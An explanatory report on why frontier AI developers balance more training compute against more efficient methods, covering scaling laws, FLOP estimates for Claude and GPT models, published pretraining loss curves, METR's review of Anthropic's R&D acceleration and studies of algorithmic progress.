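# Why frontier AI developers choose more computing power or more efficient training

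## What choices does a developer make when it trains a model?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the current best level of ability. A developer can improve on its last model in two ways. It can use more computing power, which means buying or renting more chips and running them for longer, or it can look for methods and data that get more ability out of the chips it already has. All of the large developers do both, but in different proportions. They keep most of the details secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders argue about what each one does and why.

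### From raw text to a working model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training sets those numbers, in two main stages.

The first stage is pretraining. The model works through a very large body of text and code, predicting each token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The training software compares each prediction with the actual next token, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good. The model's average error on text it has never seen is the pretraining loss, which researchers also report as log-perplexity; lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes loss as a measure of how well a raw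 model can compress text. Prediction is equivalent to compression here because a program that predicts a text well needs to store only the corrections. Kaplan adds that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model tries tasks, a program or a judge scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model learns to solve science problems, write working code and behave as a helpful assistant in this stage.

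Researchers disagree about how much of a model's final ability comes from each stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed most of it to pretraining in a November 2026 essay. He wrote that a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then uses RL and other techniques to draw out latent abilities. On OpenAI's main test set, which consists of the company's own code, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

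Loss misses a lot, though, as Pachocki concedes. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. The o-series models had been through much heavier RL. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. So RL can add a lot of ability that doesn't show up in the loss curve. These figures don't show whether RL uses computing more efficiently, because they leave out how much computing each stage took.

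### Where the chips go

The training run that produces a released model is a surprisingly small part of what a developer does with its chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million, roughly a tenth, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to other work:

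- Trial runs, in which researchers test a method on small models before they risk a large run on it. Epoch AI's figure for final runs leaves out even the "derisking runs" that prepare for a particular release.
- Synthetic data, which is training text that an existing model writes.
- Basic research with no particular model in view.

Developers also need computing power for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users or do work. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing reported computing and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at most 27% of that went to serving customers, and at least $5.9 billion to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool, so using more of them for training leaves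 fewer for experiments and serving customers.

### Counting the size of a training run

The unit of computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the training run of one model, and for pretraining there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to process one token in training. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about two occur in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, and about four in the backward pass, when the software calculates how to correct the parameters. The count usually leaves out the table that turns input tokens into numbers. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models the rule applies only to the active parameters.

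By this rule, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a realistic size. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

The rule doesn't apply as neatly to RL. The model first generates attempts, using about two operations per parameter per token. The correction step, which takes more computation, then runs only on the attempts the developer keeps. Two runs with the same token count can therefore differ considerably in FLOP.

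### What more computing buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the training run. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as parameters, data or compute grow. A convenient modern form is

L = L0 + k · E^(-a)

L is the loss, and L0 is the error that would remain even with unlimited training, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the reducible loss, which a developer can still lower. The constants k and a come from fitting the curve to real training runs. The important quantity is effective compute, E = A × C, where C is training compute in FLOP and A is training efficiency, meaning how much each FLOP achieves relative to a fixed older method.

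*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) defines the effective compute of a 2018 model as the amount of computing a developer would have needed to reach the same ability by scaling up 2012 methods. By this measure, the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of about 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) divides effective compute into "effective parameters" and "effective data", since a better method can have the same effect as adding parameters or data. Compute is proportional to the product of parameters and data, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

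Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.05. A tenfold rise in E multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(-0.05), or about 0.89, cutting it by about 11%. A hundredfold rise cuts it by about 21%, and halving it takes about a millionfold rise. These figures depend heavily on the exponent. With a at 0.15, a tenfold rise would cut the reducible loss by 29%. The 2020 fit for compute had an exponent of 0.057, but its formula had no floor, and adding one generally makes the fitted exponent larger.

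A developer also makes a choice that the formula doesn't show. For a given number of FLOP, it can train a large model on less text or a small model on more. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) works through the algebra for benchmark scores, and the same steps hold for loss. The加 derivation starts with a floor plus two penalties, one that shrinks as parameters increase (with exponent β) and one that shrinks as tokens increase (with exponent γ). Under a fixed budget, more parameters mean fewer tokens, and the best split is the one that minimizes the sum of the penalties. With that split, the loss is a floor plus a single power of compute, with exponent βγ/(β + γ). If β and γ were both 0.1, the combined exponent would be 0.05. The curve thus describes a developer that splits its budget well. A developer that splits it badly gets a higher loss for the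 same FLOP, which amounts to a lower A. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) showed that the field had been splitting its budgets badly.

Outsiders can see from a published loss curve that a company has improved, but because nobody knows L0, they can't tell from the curve alone how much effective compute the improvement took, let alone how much of that came from chips. For example, OpenAI's fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would be a 47% cut in reducible loss if L0 were 0.5, and a 33% cut if it were 0.3. If a is 0.05, the first cut would take about 320,000 times more effective compute and the second about 3,300 times.

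### Why the two routes multiply

In the formula, a gain in A has the same effect on E as an equal percentage gain in C. The tenfold rise in E could come from using ten times the FLOP with the old methods, using methods ten times as efficient with the old FLOP, or using five times the FLOP with methods twice as efficient. The predicted loss is the same in all three cases.

Computing power and training efficiency multiply, so each makes the other more valuable. For a developer that trains at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a method that doubles efficiency is worth another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. For one that trains at ten times that size, the same method is worth ten times as much computing. The company with the most chips therefore has the most to gain from good methods, and it also has the most computing power for the trial runs that find them. Any serious developer decides how to combine the two and in what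 order to add them, rather than choosing only one.

The order of these choices matters because computing capacity and new training methods have different lead times. Anthropic buys much of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the filing. A new method must pass its trial runs before a developer can use it in a large run. If it is ready a month after the large run starts, the developer usually has to save it for the next model. A developer can also postpone the large run and apply more RL to a model it already has.

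Treating A and C as independent is also a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important innovations give a larger advantage in larger runs, so A partly depends on C. A small trial can therefore understate how much a method would help at full size.

### Efficiency of what?

News coverage often uses "efficiency" for three different things, and only one of them is A.

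Training is more efficient when it takes fewer FLOP to reach a given level of ability. Researchers call a decline over time in the FLOP required "algorithmic progress". The name is slightly misleading, because Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques as sources of this progress, along with better algorithms.

Inference efficiency concerns how much computing a trained model uses to answer users. Answering takes only the forward pass, so the example model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Processing 60 trillion tokens for users would take as much computing as its pretraining did. A popular model can process that many tokens, so developers work hard to reduce the computing inference needs. But a model's using less computing per answer is not evidence that it took less computing to train.

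Hardware efficiency is how many FLOP a developer gets per dollar or per watt. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes it from algorithmic efficiency when explaining why training costs fall. OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar was reporting on hardware when she presented the first measured results from Jalapeño, the company's own chip, in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026). A better chip lets a company buy a larger C for the same money but does not change A.

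Financial figures can obscure these choices because they don't measure how many FLOP a developer used to train a model. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company attributes this fivefold rise, which could be mistaken for a gain in efficiency, to a surge in demand while it was running on capacity it had bought earlier. A task costs about 40% less with its Opus 5.5 model than with Opus 5, because of some mixture of a lower price and better efficiency.

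The three kinds affect one another and sometimes conflict. If the developer halves the example model to 50 billion active parameters and doubles its text to 40 trillion tokens, the training compute is still 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but each answer takes half as much compute. If the original split between parameters and tokens gave the lowest loss, the smaller model will be slightly worse. The developer has then given up some training efficiency for cheaper inference, which may be the right choice for a company with a great many users. In RL, however, anything that speeds up inference also makes training cheaper, because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts.

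### Four ways to explain a mix

Explanations of why a developer settles on a particular mix come in four kinds.

1. Returns. The company puts its next dollar wherever that dollar buys the most ability. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put the case for buying chips this way in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*: "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy."
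2. Commercial incentives. What the company sells, and how hard its rivals are pressing, affects which models are worth training and how soon they have to be ready.
3. Constraints of supply. The company would use more chips if it could get them. Anthropic's filing describes customer demand as consistently greater than the computing available to meet it.
4. Know-how and culture. A company can only use the methods its people know about or think to try. Pachocki remarks that in deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years.

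OpenAI's decision to use less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 fits several of these explanations. The company put its effort into reinforcement learning and other late-stage training on a smaller model. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to time, because OpenAI was under pressure from rivals, Anthropic's models had been better at coding, and scaling up late-stage training on a larger model would have required more experiments and data than the schedule allowed. Transformer also reports that companies lacked the chips to enlarge pretraining while running inference and experiments, and didn't have enough of them in one place for an efficient run of that size. These accounts are compatible, but once chips become plentiful, a company that was short of them should go back to larger runs, while one that had found a better use for its chips has no particular reason to.

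## How much computing do frontier models take to train today?

Frontier developers rarely reveal how much computing they used to train a particular model, so most figures are outsiders' guesses. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote on X that "Most of the Claude models we released this year" took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, including some that "pushed the frontier of capabilities". His colleague Jared Kaplan gave the same upper limit in a post that day and added that "in many cases they used considerably less". McCandlish later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

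"Most" refers to the number of models. Anthropic sells models in several sizes, from the small Haiku to the large Fable, so a majority could have been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP even if all the largest ones used more. McCandlish's remark about the frontier rules out the possibility that only the small models fall below that threshold, but it doesn't identify which others do.

The total for one training run also normally leaves out computing done by other models that contributed to it. If a large model writes synthetic data for a smaller one, or the smaller one learns by distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), the smaller run benefits from FLOP counted in the larger model's total. Trial runs aren't counted either. So 10^26 FLOP is roughly what a company needs to train another model when it already owns the earlier models and the research behind them. A newcomer would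 need a good deal more.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post in 凤凰网, reports that despite the figure, Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL consume so much of it. Kaplan claims that algorithmic progress has been fast enough that a model's ability no longer depends on the size of a single training run. He thinks a developer working at full speed might stay at the frontier without ever running a training job larger than 10^26 FLOP.

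### Which models are probably above the line

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute on LessWrong, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the wording is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. The models below that threshold would then include some of the Opus series, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. This is an inference from the wording and Nesov's own model of Anthropic's costs, but nothing Anthropic has published contradicts it.

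The disclosure also forced Nesov to revise an earlier estimate, and the revision is a good illustration of how such estimates go wrong. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models have about 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens per parameter. The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. Putting both into the rule of thumb for pretraining (six times parameters times tokens) gives:

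- Old guess: 6 × 6.5 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^13 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP
- New guess: 6 × 4.5 × 10^11 × 2.7 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimate of the model's size fell by less than a third, but the estimate of its training compute fell by a factor of four. If the number of tokens is proportional to the number of parameters, compute rises with the square of the model's size, so the smaller size roughly halves the compute estimate. The lower number of tokens per parameter halves it again.

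Nobody outside Anthropic can observe the model's size directly, so Nesov estimates it from the model's price, the profit margin Anthropic probably earns on it, and the share of a chip's theoretical speed that serving achieves. The old estimate put that share at 60 to 70%. If it is about 40%, a model of a given size takes more chip time per answer, so the model would have to be smaller for Anthropic to earn the same margin at the same price.

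The amount of hardware a FLOP count implies also depends on the number format. Chips can do arithmetic on 16-bit numbers or, less precisely but faster, on 8-bit numbers. Older Nvidia chips are about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and the newer Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast. Nesov assumed 8-bit training for the old figure and 16-bit training for the new one, so the FLOP count fell by a factor of four but the hardware only halved, from about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000. As far as Nesov can tell, McCandlish's figure doesn't include a number format. A run just under 10^26 FLOP occupies about twice as many H100s at 16 bits as at 8 bits.

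### Counting chips and extending trends

Outsiders can also estimate a run's computing when the number of chips leaks, by multiplying that number by the chips' speed and the length of the run. Transformer reports that leaked data studied by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second at 16 bits. If the chips averaged a third of that speed over 95 days, the run used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The main uncertainty is the one-third, which could easily be a quarter or a half, so the method is probably accurate to within a factor of two. It requires a leak, though, and no comparable chip count is public for the recent Claude models.

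When no figures have leaked, the easiest way to estimate training compute is to extend the historical trend, but this has worked badly. Each earlier GPT release used roughly a hundred times the computing of the one before, which would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than even GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's longer trend for the whole industry also predicted roughly 10^27 FLOP for the biggest models of early 2026. Most Claude models of that year used less than a tenth of that, although the largest may have come closer.

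Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, took the better approach of considering what else a company needs its chips for. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. Tying up around half the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", he told Transformer, since OpenAI also had to serve users and run experiments. The same reasoning suggests that Anthropic, which was also short of chips, would keep most of its runs well below the trend. This reasoning puts an upper limit on how much computing a sensible company would use, but it gives little indication of how far below that limit the company went.

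The next training runs may be larger than those of 2026. Researchers at Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger pretraining runs with GPT-6, but OpenAI has published no FLOP figure to confirm or refute this. Nesov expects the pretraining run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP at 16 bits. If that is right, the small runs of 2026 were partly a pause between generations of hardware.

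### Two published loss curves

Both companies have disclosed more about the results of pretraining than about its cost. Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss on 22 November 2026, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's on 4 December. The table gives selected points, mostly as 凤凰网 reports them. Lower loss is better.

| Developer | Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
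| Anthropic | Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
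| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

The companies use different test sets, and some text is easier to predict than other text, so the results don't show that Anthropic's models predict text three times as well. OpenAI's test set is a fixed sample of its own code that the models never saw in training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

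Companies also split text into tokens differently, which affects loss because it is an average per token. Suppose one company's software splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.8, for a total error of 200. If another company's software splits the same file into 200 longer tokens, an equally good model will have a loss of 1.0. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, has suggested reporting the error per byte, which would be 0.2 for both models.

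Percentage drops in total loss aren't a reliable way to compare Anthropic with OpenAI. Anthropic's loss fell by 15% between the Sonnets and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's fell by 16% between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison should use reducible loss, the part above the floor, but neither company knows its floor. Anthropic's reducible loss would have fallen by 23% with a floor of 0.1 and by 53% with a floor of 0.2.

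The timing of changes in loss is easier to compare. Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 for three consecutive releases, then dropped quickly in 2026. OpenAI's barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for a dip with the larger GPT-4.5. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in the newsletter thezvi that it then began to fall with GPT-5.3.

### Is the bend in OpenAI's curve real?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on the economics of AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible, partly because OpenAI concedes that it has only a small amount of held-out text. He is also concerned that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and that the published figures may not correct for the change.

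The change in tokenization could explain some of the flat stretch by hiding some real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer scheme has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. A switch in 2024 is a much less plausible explanation for a steep fall among models from 2026.

A shift in training data is a more plausible explanation. Pachocki cautions that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data OpenAI trained them on. By the same logic, if OpenAI's recent models saw much more code than earlier ones, their loss on a code test set would improve faster than their general ability.

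Kaplan's figures are some evidence that the bend is real, because Anthropic's curve turns down in the same year with different measurements. They would be weaker evidence if both companies had moved towards code at the same time and Anthropic's test set also contained a lot of code.

In an analysis on 24 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while the company's gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined benchmark score, had not sped up nearly as much. This may be partly because RL was already raising the company's ECI scores during the years when loss was flat.

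### Equal losses, unequal models

Pretraining loss doesn't capture all of the improvement between Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a pretraining loss of about 0.279, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. That is a gain of 10.5 points in eight months, more than twice the 4.7 points that separate Fable 5 from Fable 5.1. Kaplan attributes gains of this kind to large-scale RL.

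The newest models show smaller mismatches between loss and AECI score. Opus 5.5 has a worse loss than an unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 (0.243 versus 0.238) but a higher AECI score (177.4 versus 175.8). Anthropic's work on Opus 5.5 after pretraining more than made up for its worse loss.

So an outsider who wants to know how a developer used its computing power needs both numbers, and ideally the number of FLOP used in each stage. Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP covers the stages together, so a model could stay below it with heavy pretraining and light RL, or the reverse.

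### METR's review of Anthropic's internal data

The best evidence on whether computing or methods drove Anthropic's recent progress comes from people who saw the internal figures. METR staff examined the company's records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR lists on its own site. They had access to:

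- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- historical data on algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and RL
- training compute in many areas of work
- spending on AI agents over time
- staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews.

Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

METR's central estimate is that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On AECI alone, the speed-up since October 2025 is 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi quotes the METR report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

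This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's number is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace hasn't changed. One might expect a single jump from a larger model, but a sustained rise in speed needs a different explanation.

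METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. But training compute may well have kept growing, and contributing to progress, at about the same rate as before.

If, as a made-up example, training compute and training efficiency each used to triple every year, effective compute grew ninefold a year. Doubling the pace would fit two years of that growth into one, an 81-fold rise. If training compute still only triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, or three years of the old efficiency gains in a single year. This assumes that the index rises by a fixed amount each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor, which is only roughly true. But it explains why METR began the project expecting not to find a large acceleration. METR reasons, in the German translation of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*,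 that because of diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, such an acceleration would require a remarkable increase in some other input.

METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of its own models in research, Infobae reports, though METR considers the number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that the models work mainly as assistants to human researchers. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, which METR treats as very weak evidence. The models also need chips to run on, so gains that don't come from larger training runs can still depend on having a lot of computing power.

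METR lists several reasons why it might have the pace wrong. AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, where reinforcement learning works best, so it may overstate progress in general. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any recovery look like an acceleration. But METR might instead have underestimated the pace, because AECI has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world impact, and some growth rates had risen further just before the review ended.

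Readers also can't check the work, which is a bigger problem. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR takes no payment for such reviews, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but accepts free access to models from the companies it studies. The finding on training compute deserves more weight than most of the report's conclusions because METR saw the compute figures and needed less interpretation to reach it.

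### OpenAI's explanation is different

In a footnote to the essay, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes the steep fall in OpenAI's loss mostly to "long term research and compute investments" and to a lesser extent to automation. Pachocki adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

This doesn't directly contradict METR's figure of 80% for Anthropic, because METR was explaining a faster rise in a benchmark index that captures RL, whereas Pachocki was explaining a faster fall in pretraining loss. Research that began years ago can also produce sudden gains when enough chips arrive to use it at full scale. Pachocki's phrase combines research and computing, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing the training compute for two or three points on its curve.

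### Does Anthropic train more efficiently than its rivals?

McCandlish believes it does but acknowledges that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, IT之家 reports. The claim was part of an argument for a lower legal threshold, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers. That makes the claim somewhat more credible, since companies don't usually volunteer for extra regulation. However, it also makes Anthropic, a newly listed company, look good.

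Testing the claim would require the training compute of a model from each company and its score on a common measure of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 on AECI, slightly below Opus 5.5 at 177.4 and Fable 5.2 at 179.4. The comparison favours Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one. Even so, the scores are close enough that the company with the smaller training run would probably be more efficient. But nobody has published the size of GPT-6.2 Astra's run, and Anthropic hasn't given separate totals for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2.

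Outsiders' overestimates of Anthropic's training compute are not much help either, because outsiders used the same methods on OpenAI and Google and may have overestimated their compute by just as much. Anthropic's belief might also have been correct in 2025 but be out of date now, given how quickly OpenAI's loss has fallen since.

Microsoft has come closest to making a proper test possible. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and reported a loss of 0.819, about the same as the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies split text into tokens the same way, so the losses are directly comparable. If each company also published its model's training compute, anyone could calculate which one got more out of each FLOP in pretraining.

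Google has published neither a loss curve nor training totals for its recent models. After OpenAI's essay appeared, Mowshowitz called on Google to release its losses, and 凤凰网 reports similar calls after Kaplan's post. Google's curve would help explain why loss began to fall faster in 2026. If Google's loss also began to fall faster that year, the cause is probably something the large developers share, such as better chips or AI help with research. If it didn't, OpenAI and Anthropic may have found methods that Google lacks.

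## Do efficiency gains come from ideas or from scale?

METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up, which leaves better methods and better data as the main candidates. Some of the most valuable ideas in the history of language models improved small training runs only slightly but large ones a great deal. If that is the usual pattern, a company can't simply choose efficiency instead of computing power, even if it can come up with the ideas without buying more chips.

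### Threefold a year

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. It found that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, or about 22,000-fold in total.

One estimate of the rate of progress uses published results for hundreds of models, including each one's size, amount of training data, release date and error in predicting text. It comes from fitting a formula in which more parameters and data lower the error, and each parameter and token counts for more each year. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement that best fits the records, and it covers only pretraining.

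In this formula, the quality of methods depends only on the date, as if every company had equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's newsletter, a co-author of the paper now calls that assumption clearly false. If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, the formula can't cleanly separate the effects of methods and size. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Even without that correction, a recalculation with newer data gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

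### Catching up is faster than leading

Estimates for recent models are much higher. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly later developers matched a given benchmark score with less compute. For each score, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least training compute at the time. The compute needed to reach a score falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

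The individual lines range from about twofold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, because their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weak methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them and got 16-fold and 44-fold, Shah withdrew that objection. Shah still thinks the figures are too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, but agrees that threefold is too low for this kind of progress.

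Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and may know roughly how the leader got there. It can also use distillation, in which one model learns from another. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and needed about 3% of the compute.

Suppose a leader uses 10^26 FLOP to reach a new level of ability, and a rival gets there a year later with 5 × 10^24. That is a 20-fold saving, but the leader can't expect the compute in its own next run to be 20 times as effective. Some of the rival's saving came from training on the outputs of a model that another developer had already trained, and the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Measuring progress at the frontier requires knowing how the old methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave them. Researchers usually estimate this by training small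 models with the old methods and extrapolating the results to larger scales.

### Taking a modern model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT did this for the methods behind the 22,000-fold figure. They started with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. Almost all current language models use this network design, which was introduced in 2017. In tests called ablations, they replaced one modern component at a time with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

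Most of the components made little difference. Among changes to the network, moving the step that keeps its internal numbers at a manageable size helped most, reducing the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of representing the order of tokens reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the simple formula each unit applies to its input, by a factor of 1.17. Changing the schedule for making smaller adjustments to the network as training proceeds saved less than 5%.

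The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four of the improvements gives a combined gain of about a factor of 3.4, but when the team reverted all four at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. Their explanation is that the parts of a network suit one another, so an old component does worse in a modern network than in the one it came from. A company that multiplies the gains its researchers report for separate improvements will therefore overestimate the combined gain.

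At this small size, the full change from the leading pre-2017 design to a modern Transformer increased training efficiency by a factor of about 6.3. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture of experts (a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token) brings the total to about 60. A factor of more than 350 remains unexplained.

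### The gap widens with compute

The older design is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes text in order and keeps a running summary. A Transformer can compare any two tokens in a passage directly. The MIT team trained both at several sizes, up to 11 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers, and fitted a scaling law to each.

The two curves have different exponents, a_T for the Transformer and a_L for the LSTM. To match the loss of a Transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs a constant times C^(a_T/a_L) FLOP. Dividing by C gives the Transformer's advantage:

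gain = constant × C^(a_T/a_L − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every size, but if the Transformer's exponent is larger, the gain grows with C. In the experiments, the gain was about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. This thirtyfold rise in compute multiplied the gain by about four, and at that rate each further tenfold rise would multiply it by about 2.6. The other improvements combined barely changed the exponent.

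The team found one more change whose value depends strongly on scale, the 2022 correction to how developers split their compute between parameters and text. For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the frontier in 2023, they estimate:

- 725-fold from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer
- 3.7-fold from the better split
- 2.6-fold from everything else.

These multiply to a gain of roughly 6,930-fold, within a factor of about three of the older estimate. The two scale-dependent changes account for 89% of the gain, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. A later revision of the paper lowers the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

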